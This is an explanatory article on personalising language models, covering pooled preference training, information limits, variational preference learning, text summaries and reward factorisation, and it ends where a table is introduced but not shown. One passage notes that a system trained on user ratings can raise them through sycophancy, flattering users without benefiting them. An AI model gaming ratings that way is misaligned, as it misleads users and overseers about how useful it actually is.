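# Conditioning language models on individual user data: models and evaluation

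## What it means to condition a language model on one person

Personalising a language model means changing its outputs for one person using data about that person. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and by default they give everyone the same kind of answer to the same question. A personalised model also uses information specific to the user, such as a standing request for short answers, facts about their work, or notes from last month's conversations. In early 2024, OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT that carries preferences and personal details from one conversation into later ones.

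Before release, developers adjust language models to human preferences and values, usually those of a population. This process is called alignment. Personalised alignment instead uses the preferences and values of one person. A generic model has no data about the person it is answering. Researchers have to test whether personal data makes answers more useful or empathic than a generic model's, whether it gives the user more control, and what drawbacks it has. But part of the answer follows from probability theory, without an experiment.

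### Adding the user to next-word prediction

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train these models, sets out:

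p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give real text as high a probability as possible.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, add one term to each factor:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ)

Uᵢ stands for the user, so the next word now depends on both the earlier words and the user. Kirk and colleagues compare the result to a bespoke suit. Their definition excludes choosing, from several ready-made models, the one closest to one's views.

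A later definition, in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), assumes less about what the model receives. It describes a personalised model as one that picks the most probable response given a query and a collection of the user's data. A program has access only to such data, including a profile, ratings and old messages, and never to the person. The data may be sparse, out of date or wrong.

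Leaving the user out of the formula has a definite consequence. By the ordinary rules of probability, the best prediction without Uᵢ is a weighted average over everyone who might be asking:

p(next word | earlier words) = the sum, over all possible users, of p(user | earlier words) × p(next word | earlier words, user)

A generic model can do no better than this average. But the weights in the average shift with the conversation. For example, a question full of medical jargon probably comes from someone with medical training. So in principle, even a model without a profile adapts somewhat to the person typing.

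*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how far real models are from that ideal. The researchers took volunteers' conversations with chatbots, appended a high-stakes question such as what salary to ask for, and recorded the answers of three openly available models. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between conversation histories, but the statistically significant gaps between the demographic groups that lay furthest apart averaged only about $360. The researchers also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven attributes of each writer from a single conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. The topic of the earlier chat, such as job hunting or travel, was the best predictor of the advice. The earlier chat thus changed the answers a great deal,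 but mostly for reasons unconnected with an accurate picture of the writer. The three models that gave the advice were fairly small and had to answer in a word or a number without reasoning first, so larger systems may behave differently.

### What the data are, and where they enter

Surveys of the field sort user data in slightly different ways. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) separates fixed attributes, interaction history, text that the user has written, and choices between pairs of responses; Liu and colleagues add relationships, such as friends and family. For most purposes four kinds are enough:

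- Stated preferences, such as "keep it brief" or "I am a vegetarian".
- Ratings, corrections and choices between responses.
- Demographics, such as age, occupation and country.
- Chat history, and other text by the user.

Some of these signals are explicit, meaning that the user gives them on purpose. Others are implicit, meaning that a developer infers them from the user's behaviour. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) counts even the timing of a person's replies as an implicit signal. Signals also differ in how directly they relate to what a person wants. Demographics, for example, are easy to collect but reveal little about whether someone likes bullet points. An experiment in *PRISM-X* (2026) therefore compares a prompt containing only demographics with one containing a short description of the user, which another language model writes from the user's demographics, stated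 preferences and rated conversations.

Data about the user can enter a system in three places: the prompt, the weights and the reward model.

Prompt-based personalisation puts a user profile, or memory from earlier conversations, into the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. The user term in the formula then becomes part of the earlier words. The difficulty is choosing which user data to include. Liu and colleagues point out that summaries save space but may lose detail, while searching the full records keeps the detail but may retrieve the wrong records.

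Personalised fine-tuning changes the weights so that part of the model represents one person. Keeping a complete copy of a large model for each user is impractical. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to train a small add-on with less than 1% of the model's parameters and keep the rest frozen. A developer can also train a user embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents one user within a shared model. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes a design in which each embedding is the sum of a common part and a personal offset. New users have no offset yet, so unless they supply a description of themselves, they get only the common part, which amounts to a generic model.

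The remaining place where user data can enter is the reward model, a separate model that scores a response by how much people, or one person, would prefer it. A developer can use a personal reward model to steer a shared language model towards responses that a given user would score highly.

The best route is still partly a matter of opinion. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that prompts can guide surface behaviour but do not easily change the underlying reasoning. She expects a combination to work best, with prompts for the immediate context and training for stable tastes. This is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

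### Scores from comparisons

Reward models learn to score responses through preference training, which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the choices, using the same assumption about how people choose.

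That assumption is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. Each response has a hidden strength, a positive number, and a judge picks response 1 over response 2 with probability

P(1 over 2) = strength₁ / (strength₁ + strength₂)

If each strength takes the form eʳ, where r is the score, and d = r₁ − r₂ is the difference between the two scores, the formula becomes

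P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because the probability depends only on the difference. To fit the scores, the developer minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the response people chose. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

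The formula also runs backwards, from observed choices to scores, since d = ln(P / (1 − P)). The trouble for individuals starts there.

### Two users and their average

Suppose Ada prefers a short answer to a long one with probability 0.9, and Ben with probability 0.1. The Bradley-Terry model scores the short answer 2.2 points above the long one when fitted only to Ada's choices, and 2.2 points below when fitted only to Ben's. Pooled fine-tuning trains on many people's preferences without recording who holds which. If a developer pools equal numbers of comparisons from Ada and Ben, short answers win half of them, so P = 0.5 and the score difference d is 0.

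A score difference of zero does not push the language model towards shorter or longer answers, even though Ada and Ben both have strong and consistent preferences. The standard version of the third step penalises drift from the starting model, so two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had before training. If the starting model favoured short answers, the trained model still does, which suits Ada only by chance and does not suit Ben.

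*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss as a game. A player picks one of two responses before seeing a randomly chosen user, and scores if that user prefers the pick. If the users are Ada and Ben, the player scores half the time with any strategy. A player who sees the user first can give Ada the short answer and Ben the long one, and scores 90% of the time. The paper shows that seeing the user first never lowers the best expected score, and raises it whenever the best pick differs between users.

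Pooling is worse for the minority when the groups are unequal in size. With three users like Ada for each one like Ben, short answers win 70% of the pooled comparisons. The system is then off by 0.2 for the Adas and by 0.6 for the Bens, and it will favour short answers for everybody. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a pooled reward model reproduces the share of people who chose each response, and that its error for the smaller group grows as the larger group grows. The harm can be more serious than answers of the wrong length. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. This is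 slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information that they need to pay for college.

Pooling also doesn't always favor the response with the highest average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by how often, on average, they beat the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count, which ignores how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries (a score of 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), another strongly prefers short ones (the same scores reversed), and the third mildly prefers medium (1, against 0 for both others). Averaged over the types, short and long score 1.33 each and medium scores 1. But medium beats each of the others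 in about 50.3% of pooled comparisons, because the third type's mild preference counts as a full vote. Pooled training therefore ranks medium first, which is the wrong order if the goal is to maximize average satisfaction.

Gârbacea concludes from results like these that current training serves an "average user" who matches no real person, and that personalisation benefits minorities without making the majority worse off. Theory supports the claim about the majority only under some conditions. Barreto and colleagues show that where people agree, a reward model that distinguishes between users generally needs more training data to reach the same accuracy, because it has more to learn and the distinctions don't improve its predictions. Li and colleagues also accept the assumption of uniform preferences for matters such as factuality and safety. For example, Ada and Ben may prefer answers of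 different lengths, but they don't need different answers about the dose of a medicine.

A developer also has to find out whether an even split reflects a real difference between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous comparisons cannot show this, however many are collected. A 50/50 result could come from a crowd that chooses at random, two camps with firm and opposite tastes, or people who have no preference but have to pick an answer. Asking the same person twice helps. Two labels from people drawn at random from the Adas and Bens disagree 50% of the time, while two labels from one person disagree only 18% of the time. If everyone chose at random, both figures would be 50%. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their taste, so people who remember and repeat their first answer would look more consistent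 than they are.

All of this requires a record of who made each choice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) observes that users cannot be sorted into groups when they are unlabelled and may each supply only one comparison. Such a record is easy to keep in principle, since Barreto and colleagues ask only for an anonymous identifier with each comparison, which data collectors normally have already.

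### The information limit

Labels show that Ada and Ben differ. They do not tell a system which of the two has just opened a conversation, and for that it needs data about the person who is present. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, state how much such data can achieve. Let S be the user's true state (goals, constraints, preferences), H the history available to the system, and A what the system does. Then

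I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The system computes its response from the history and general knowledge that is the same for everyone, so the response cannot contain more information about the user's state than the history does.

Ada and Ben illustrate the limit. If either is equally likely to be typing, identifying which one it is takes one bit of information. With no history, the system has none of that information, and half of its answers will suit the user. Seeing the person choose once between a short answer and a long one provides about 0.53 bits. The best policy is then to repeat the chosen length, which succeeds 82% of the time. The system identifies the user correctly from the choice nine times in ten, and its answer then suits with probability 0.9; otherwise it suits with probability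 0.1. One observed choice therefore provides most of the possible improvement from 50% to the 90% achievable when the user is known. Methods that infer a latent user variable, an unobserved quantity that explains a person's choices, use the same effect with many more dimensions than length.

A more capable model can make better use of a user's history, but it cannot add information about the user that the history lacks. More data does not guarantee a better answer either, because the system still has to pick out what matters for the task. Talebirad and colleagues propose testing whether missing data limits a system by keeping the model fixed and varying only what it can observe.

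The inequality also does not measure the quality of responses. A system could identify its user perfectly and then give Ada the long answer and Ben the short one. Its responses would depend on the user as much as possible, a full bit, but would suit the user only 10% of the time. The salary advice that shifted with the topic of an earlier chat is a real case of dependence without evident benefit. Showing that a model answers differently for different people is therefore no evidence that it answers better.

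"Better" has two meanings here, and Talebirad and colleagues give each its own symbol. The first is the user's immediate evaluation, such as a rating or an accepted suggestion, and the second is the user's judgement on reflection, perhaps much later, of whether the response did them good. Systems can learn from ratings straight away, but reflective judgements arrive late or never. A system that trains on ratings can raise them without doing its users any more good, for example through sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. Kirk and colleagues likewise do not assume that a personalised model produces outcomes its user would endorse on reflection, least of all when it learns from implicit signals.

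### Benefits and risks as hypotheses

Kirk and colleagues organised the possible effects of personalisation into a taxonomy of benefits and risks. The benefits and risks for the individual user are as follows.

| Possible benefit | Possible risk |
|---|---|
| Efficiency: the user reaches an answer with fewer prompts | Effort: the user does unpaid work by giving feedback |
| Usefulness: answers fit the user's needs and knowledge | Dependency: over-reliance and excessive use |
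| Respect for values: the model adapts to different beliefs | Bias reinforcement: the model confirms what the user already thinks |
| Autonomy: the user controls how the model behaves | Profiling: the system puts people in categories without their consent |
| Empathy and companionship: the user feels understood | Anthropomorphism: the user credits the model with human traits and forms unhealthy attachments |
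| | Privacy: the provider collects more, and more sensitive, personal data |

They see possible gains for society in inclusion, representation, participation and productivity. They also see risks of unequal access, polarisation, malicious use such as targeted persuasion, job losses and environmental harm.

These entries are hypotheses. In 2024 there were few personalised language models to study, so Kirk and colleagues drew on earlier lists of AI harms, research on social media, recommender systems and personalised news, and technical studies of steering language models. Their argument about dependency, for instance, relies on research on internet addiction and social media. The analogy may hold, but a chatbot that answers questions differs from a feed that competes for attention. Kirk and colleagues did not rank the entries by probability or severity.

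Each hypothesis needs different evidence. Testing usefulness requires the same people to compare a personalised model with a generic one without knowing which is which. Dependency develops over days or months, so a single session cannot reveal it. Testing bias reinforcement requires comparing how often a model sides with a user when it has their profile and when it does not. Neplenbroek and colleagues have partly tested profiling, and found that even a large model guessed most attributes poorly from one conversation. By the information limit, a history spanning months could reveal much more.

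Autonomy is the hardest entry to assess. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that most users have little influence over how developers design these systems, and that personal memory and fine-tuning restore some of it. How much they restore depends on how an assistant stores its memories, whether the user can read and delete them, and what limits the law and the provider place on personalisation. It also depends on the source of the data. Kirk and colleagues expect profiling and invasions of privacy to be more likely when a system infers traits from behaviour, and expect explicit ratings to do more to narrow what a person sees.

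They also warn that a benefit and a risk often have the same cause. People may come to rely too much on a model because it is useful, and a conversation that feels more empathic may lead a user to disclose more than they meant to. An experiment that measured only satisfaction would count these risks as successes along with the benefits.

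## Variational preference learning: inferring a user's preferences from a few choices

Variational preference learning (VPL) estimates a person's preferences from a few of their choices between responses. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) assume that a latent user variable explains those choices. Their system estimates the variable from a few labelled pairs and passes the estimate to a reward model that all users share. It needs a record of which choices came from the same person, but no demographics or written profile.

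### Updating on three choices

Suppose that users come in two equally common types. Users of the first type choose a short answer over a long one with probability 0.7, and users of the second type do so with probability 0.3. A new user chooses the short answer three times in a row.

The first type does this with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and the second with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Bayes' rule weights each type by how well it predicted the choices:

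P(first type | three short) = (0.5 × 0.343) / (0.5 × 0.343 + 0.5 × 0.027) = 0.927

To predict the fourth choice, average the two types' behaviour using the new weights:

P(fourth choice is short) = 0.927 × 0.7 + 0.073 × 0.3 = 0.671

Before any choices, this prediction was 0.5. It rises to 0.58 after one short choice, 0.638 after two and 0.671 after three, but it can never pass 0.7. Even a system that knew the user's type for certain would guess wrong three times in ten, because people of that type do not always choose the same way. An accuracy well below 100% therefore does not prove that a system has misjudged its users.

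### A reward that depends on the user

VPL replaces the two types with a list of numbers, z, and the fixed probabilities with a neural network. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so a response A has the score r(A, z), and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A over B | z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(A, z) − r(B, z)

The model can now give the same pair opposite scores for two people with different values of z, rather than having to average them.

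The difficulty is that nobody observes z. To fit the model in the usual way, a developer would need the probability of each recorded choice averaged over every value that z might take:

P(A over B) = ∫ P(A over B | z) p(z) dz

The prior p(z) is the distribution of z before the system has seen any choices. In the example, this integral was a sum of two terms. But in the smaller of the two language models that Poddar and colleagues used, z has 512 dimensions, so a grid with ten values per dimension would contain 10⁵¹² points, too many to sum over. The integral also has no exact formula, because it contains a neural network. Bayes' rule has the same kind of integral in its denominator, so the exact posterior, the distribution of z after the choices, can't be computed either.

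Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with a learned approximation. In VPL, a second network, the encoder, takes several pairs labelled by the same person and outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension of z, which define a distribution q. In the language version, a language model turns each prompt and response into a vector. A small network combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, and an attention layer merges the person's pairs into one estimate. The reward model draws a value of z from q and uses it to score new responses. The encoder produces an estimate for a new user in a single pass, without further training.

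The encoder and the reward model train together to maximise

(average of log P(observed choice | z) over z drawn from q) − β × KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is higher when the system predicts people's choices well. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimate has moved from the prior. In the example, the divergence is zero before any choices and 0.62 bits after three. The weight β sets how strongly the expression penalizes this divergence. When β is 1, the expression is never larger than the logarithm of the intractable probability, so statisticians call it the evidence lower bound.

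The penalty discourages the encoder from inferring too much from a few labels. It also keeps the estimates for real users in the region the prior covers, so a value of z drawn from the prior describes a plausible user, which the next step relies on.

### From scores to behaviour

A developer trains a policy, the part of a system that chooses actions or writes text, to earn high scores. For one policy to serve many users, their scores must be comparable. Pairwise choices do not guarantee this because they reveal only differences between scores, and even the size of a difference can be arbitrary. If a person always picks the short answer, a wider gap between the scores always fits the data slightly better, so the fitted gap depends on when training stops. Poddar and colleagues found in their experiments that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales.

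Their remedy is to replace the raw score with a probability:

scaled reward of A for z = average of P(A over B | z) over a sample of alternatives B

The result lies between 0 and 1 for everyone. It is the Borda count that pooled training produces, but computed separately for each user.

During training, the developer repeatedly draws a z from the prior, computes rewards for an imaginary user with that z, and trains a policy that receives z as an input. A real user then labels a few pairs, the encoder estimates their z, and the policy runs with that estimate.

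Poddar and colleagues tested this last step only on simulated control tasks. In one, an agent had to navigate a maze to the user's preferred location. In another, a household robot had to put a bowl in whichever of five places the user preferred, for up to 100 simulated users with different rankings. Policies trained on pooled preferences settled on one location or picked at random, while VPL's policies usually reached the place the user wanted. The language experiments stopped at the reward model, so they show how well VPL predicts choices but not whether a chatbot built on it writes better answers.

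### Choosing the next question

Because the encoder outputs a distribution, a system can work out which question would teach it most about the user. The expected gain from a question is the mutual information between z and the answer:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if z were known

After the user in the example chooses the short response three times, 0.38 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty about the user's type remain. A fourth question about length would remove only 0.033 bits on average. If 90% of the first type and 10% of the second would say yes to another question, such as whether to include a worked example, that question would remove 0.161 bits, about five times as much. A question that both types answer yes to equally often removes no uncertainty about the type, even if the answers are hard to predict.

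VPL applies this rule to whole sets of questions. After training, the developer samples many sets of two to eight pairs, computes the gain across every combination of answers, and keeps the best set. Every new user gets the same questions, so the second question does not depend on the first answer, as it could in the example. In the simulated tasks, the selected questions needed half as many answers as random ones to reach the same performance. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the technique could transfer to language models, but they did not test this.

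### Results with constructed users

All the users in VPL's language experiments were simulated. The simpler dataset, Pets, contains GPT-4-written sentences about four animals. Its two types of user both like birds best and rabbits least, but they rank dogs and cats in opposite order. The encoder receives between one and four of a user's choices.

The harder datasets come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Each constructed user always picks the response that scores higher on one of these attributes. UF-P-2 has two such users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and contains only the pairs on which they disagree, roughly 4,000 in total. UF-P-4 has one user for each attribute and about 7,500 pairs per user. The encoder receives eight choices in UF-P-2 and two to eight in UF-P-4.

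With GPT-2 as the base model, VPL correctly predicted 100% of choices between dogs and cats, compared with 63.3% for a generic Bradley-Terry model. It scored 74.8% against the generic model's 49.8% on UF-P-2, and 61.5% against 53.5% on UF-P-4. With the larger Llama 2 7B, VPL scored 76.4% on UF-P-2 and the generic model scored 47.2%. The other baseline was Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, which estimates how widely scores vary across the population but not which user is choosing. It did better than the generic model on choices between dogs and cats (70.6%) and about the same on UltraFeedback.

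VPL remained more accurate than both baselines when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels given to its encoder. When they flipped half, the labels carried no information about the user, and VPL's accuracy fell to that of the generic model. On data from a single constructed user, VPL and the generic model both scored about 77%, so VPL's added components did not reduce accuracy when there was nothing to personalise.

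These are good results on an easy version of the problem. UF-P-2 has only two types of user, as in the example of Ada and Ben, so a single bit of information identifies the user, and all eight of the encoder's examples help determine it. Real people's preferences vary more than this, and most of their choices reveal less about what they prefer.

For the UltraFeedback experiments, Poddar and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the second term of the objective. The remaining term is highest when the encoder puts all its probability on the single best value of z, so nothing in training encourages the encoder to represent uncertainty. The UltraFeedback results therefore support making the reward depend on the user, but they do not test the uncertainty estimates needed to choose questions.

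### Whether the model uses the variable

A reward model that receives z can still ignore it. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that this often happens in VPL, a failure known as posterior collapse. The encoder gives the same output for every user, and the system becomes a generic model. The paper identifies two causes. Choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training. The reward model can also predict many choices without z, because it receives the full prompt and response. Once the reward model stops using z, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by returning the prior.

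To check for collapse, they reverse every choice in a user's record, creating a fictitious person with the opposite tastes, and run the encoder again. In a healthy model, the mean of z changes sign and the variance stays the same, whereas in a collapsed model neither changes.

On UF-P-4, VPL collapsed at all three values of β tested, with both a 3-billion and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as the generic model's. The UF-P-2 results show that z can also vary between users without improving predictions. Around 90% of its dimensions did so with some settings, yet the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.7%, against 62.6% for Bradley-Terry.

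Kim and Kim build the diagnostic into training by penalising the encoder unless its estimates for a user and for the reversed user mirror each other. Their method also allows more complicated distributions than VPL does, and gives z more influence on the reward when the evidence about the user is strong. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on UF-P-4 from 57.1% to 62.2%, and no run collapsed. Accuracy on UF-P-2 rose by only one point.

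VPL's original 25-point advantage on UF-P-2 thus shrank to almost nothing. The two tests used different base models and values of β, among other differences. The data probably differed as well, since a generic model cannot score 62% on pairs that two equally common users always judge in opposite ways. The later result shows that VPL's success depends heavily on the setup, but it does not refute the earlier one.

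### Text summaries in place of a vector

Another explanation for VPL's trouble is that a list of numbers is a poor way to represent what a person's choices reveal. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces z with a short text summary. In its method, PLUS, a language model writes the summary from a user's past conversations or choices, and a reward model takes it as input along with each response. Yanming Wan and Natasha Jaques worked on both PLUS and VPL.

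The two models train in alternation. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries. The summariser then learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for summaries that lead the reward model to give the user's actual choice a higher probability. Because summaries are judged by how well they help predict choices, nobody has to define a good summary in advance.

This training matters more than the size of the summariser. For a user in the Pets data who liked cats, an untrained summariser wrote that the user preferred short, factual information, which described the examples accurately but missed the relevant preference. The trained one wrote that the user was interested in cats. On UF-P-2, summaries from GPT-4o without this training gave 59.3% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, while a trained 3-billion-parameter summariser gave 69.4% with a reward model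 one-sixth that size. Bradley-Terry scored 58.1% and VPL 58.4%. A reward model given the user's true type in words scored 69.1%, so the trained summaries captured nearly all the relevant information about the user's type. They captured less on UF-P-4, where PLUS scored 62.1% and the model given the true type scored 70.6%.

Nam and colleagues also tested whether the systems had learned to infer a user's preference or only to recognise two groups. They trained the systems on people who preferred cats or dogs and tested them on people who preferred rabbits or birds. VPL's score fell from 100% to 44.8%, roughly chance, while PLUS still scored 93.7%. A system that put the user's raw choices in the reward model's prompt, without a summary, scored 72.5%.

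Text has practical advantages as well. PLUS can learn from ordinary conversations, in which people rarely label one response as better than another, and its summaries also work with models not trained to use them. Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the summaries of 308 new users, and a reward model trained on people's stated preferences rated the resulting responses above GPT-4o's default ones 72% of the time. No user saw the responses. Users could in principle read and correct their own summaries, which they could not do with 512 numbers, but Nam and colleagues did not test this.

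### Few labels per person

PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with about 20 language models and rated the responses. Each person contributed fewer than six conversations on average, so an estimate of one person's preferences based only on their own choices is bound to be rough. Two methods from 2026 also use data from other users.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, keep VPL's encoder but change what happens around it. Their method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), works in three steps:

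1. Each labelled pair produces its own estimate of the user, with a mean and a variance. The system combines them by giving each a weight of one over its variance. An estimate with variance 1 thus counts four times as much as one with variance 4, and the combined estimate becomes more certain with every pair.
2. The system compares the user with a small set of preference styles that it has learned from the whole population. Each style has its own reward function. The closer a user is to a style, the more weight that style's function receives in the user's reward. Earlier methods gave each user a fixed set of weights, whereas VRF's weights also take into account how uncertain the estimate is.
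3. When the styles relevant to a user disagree about a pair, the system makes a more cautious prediction. It divides the score difference by √(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² measures the disagreement. For instance, a difference of 2.2 normally means a probability of 0.9, but with σ² = 4 it means only 0.8.

On synthetic users with very diverse tastes, VRF predicted 95.3% of choices, compared with 90.4% for Bradley-Terry and 86.6% for VPL. Its lead was smaller on human data. On PRISM and a set of human comparisons between summaries, VRF scored between 62% and 63%, Bradley-Terry between 60% and 61%, and VPL between 57% and 60%. VPL therefore did worse than Bradley-Terry, which has no personalisation. For new users on PRISM, VRF's lead over the next best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when only one labelled pair was available. This is consistent with the shared styles making up for missing data.

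VRF's probabilities are also better calibrated on PRISM. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, such as when a model is right on only 70% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. On PRISM, this error fell from 0.084 with Bradley-Terry to 0.027 with VRF, but it rose slightly on the larger version of the summary data.

The problem is even harder in federated learning, where each device trains on its own user's choices and sends only the results to a central server. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that plain VPL tends to collapse in this setting, because a device with few labels incurs the full penalty for moving away from the prior but gains little accuracy. They replace the generic prior with a mixture of other users'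 distributions, and each device learns which of those users to resemble. They also add a training term that separates different groups of users.

They constructed half of their users to care only about helpfulness and the other half only about harmlessness. Unlike Poddar and colleagues, they also trained a language model conditioned on z, and GPT-4o compared its responses with those of an unadapted model. For users who had taken part in training, plain VPL won 56% of comparisons on helpfulness and 84% on harmlessness. For new users this fell to 49% and 75%, no better overall than the generic federated methods. The modified version won 65% and 94% for existing users, and 63% and 91% for new ones. It had some advantage because the researchers set the number of groups to two, which matched the way they had constructed the data.

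The privacy gain is also partial. Raw choices stay on the device, but each device sends the server the mean and variance of its user's z, which together give a compressed description of that user's preferences. The server then sorts users into groups by their means.

### Real people and stable preferences

The table gives the percentage of choices each system predicted correctly. The base model and version of the data vary from row to row, so only results within the same row can be compared reliably.

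| Test | Users | Bradley-Terry | VPL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues | Constructed | 49.8 | 74.8 | – |
| UF-P-2, Nam and colleagues | Constructed | 58.1 | 58.4 | 69.4 (PLUS) |
| UF-P-2, Kim and Kim | Constructed | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 (swap-guided) |
| UF-P-4, Poddar and colleagues | Constructed | 53.5 | 61.5 | – |
| UF-P-4, Nam and colleagues | Constructed | 53.5 | 54.2 | 62.1 (PLUS) |
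| UF-P-4, Kim and Kim | Constructed | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 (swap-guided) |
| PRISM, Nam and colleagues | Real | 59.8 | 60.4 | 62.9 (PLUS) |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | Real | 60.1 | 59.2 | 62–63 (VRF) |

With real people, the best personalised methods beat a generic model by only two or three points. The PLUS figure applies only to people whose other conversations were in the training data. For new PRISM users, Nam and colleagues report that VPL, PLUS and the method that puts raw choices in the prompt all performed poorly.

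It is hard to say how much more accurate systems could become, because nobody knows how much these people's own inconsistency limits accuracy.

The gains may also be small because people's tastes are less stable than the methods assume. To test PLUS on PRISM, Nam and colleagues used five of a person's conversations to predict choices in a sixth, usually on another subject. This works only if the person wants the same things throughout. Someone may well want brief answers about cooking and long ones about politics, and a single z can express this only if the reward model has learned to combine it with the topic. Preferences can also change over time. In the two-type example, a user who has picked the short answer twenty times and then changes their mind must pick the long one twenty times before the system rates the two types as equally likely. VPL's encoder treats a person's choices as a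 set and gives recent ones no priority. Lee and colleagues leave both varying contexts and evolving preferences to future work.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) raises a different doubt, about whether learning from choices adds anything when the model already has a profile of the user. The researchers gave a language model a summary of a user and had it write 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit that user. Each of several methods then picked one as the best. The researchers scored each pick from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with an explanation based on the user's own review. On Amazon data, VPL, which received labelled pairs built from up to eight of the user's earlier interactions, scored 0.263, and a small ranking model that used only the summary scored 0.264. The two were equally close on data from Yelp and Google.

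Ma and colleagues then gave each user somebody else's data. The score changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including VPL, while the best method in the comparison led VPL by about 0.005. Their explanation is that the summary in the prompt had already tailored all 64 candidates to the right person, so the methods only had to recognise a good explanation, a task that differs little between users. But the labelled pairs in this experiment came from overlap scores, not from users' choices, so real choices might still add information a profile lacks.

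## Reward factorisation: describing a user as weights on shared preferences

In variational preference learning, a neural network turns the hidden user variable into scores, and it is hard to tell what any part of that variable does. Reward factorisation computes the scores with a weighted sum instead. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call their version PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They assume that a few qualities of a response account for most differences in taste, and that people differ in how much they like or dislike each one.

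### A score as a weighted sum

PReF measures each quality with a base reward function φ, which gives a response the same number whoever is asking. Each user has one weight λ per function:

user's score for a response = λ₁ × φ₁ + λ₂ × φ₂ + … + λₙ × φₙ

These weights are a handful of numbers that describe one user, and they are separate from the language model's billions of parameters. A negative weight means the user dislikes the corresponding quality.

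Suppose Cara has a weight of 1.5 on detail and −0.5 on warmth. Response A scores 0.8 higher than response B on detail and 0.4 higher on warmth. For Cara, the score difference is

d = 1.5 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0

and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.73 that she prefers A. Dev, with weights of −1.0 and 1.0, has a difference of −0.4 and prefers A with probability 0.40.

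The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Someone with weights of 0.15 and −0.05 has the same priorities as Cara, but the difference in reward is only 0.1, so they choose A with probability 0.52. Even a system that knew these weights exactly could do little better than chance at picking the response this person prefers.

### Finding the base functions

PReF learns the base functions from a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. No one specifies detail or warmth in advance. The table below shows the score differences for three users and three pairs. The brackets show each user's weights, and each pair's differences, on detail and warmth.

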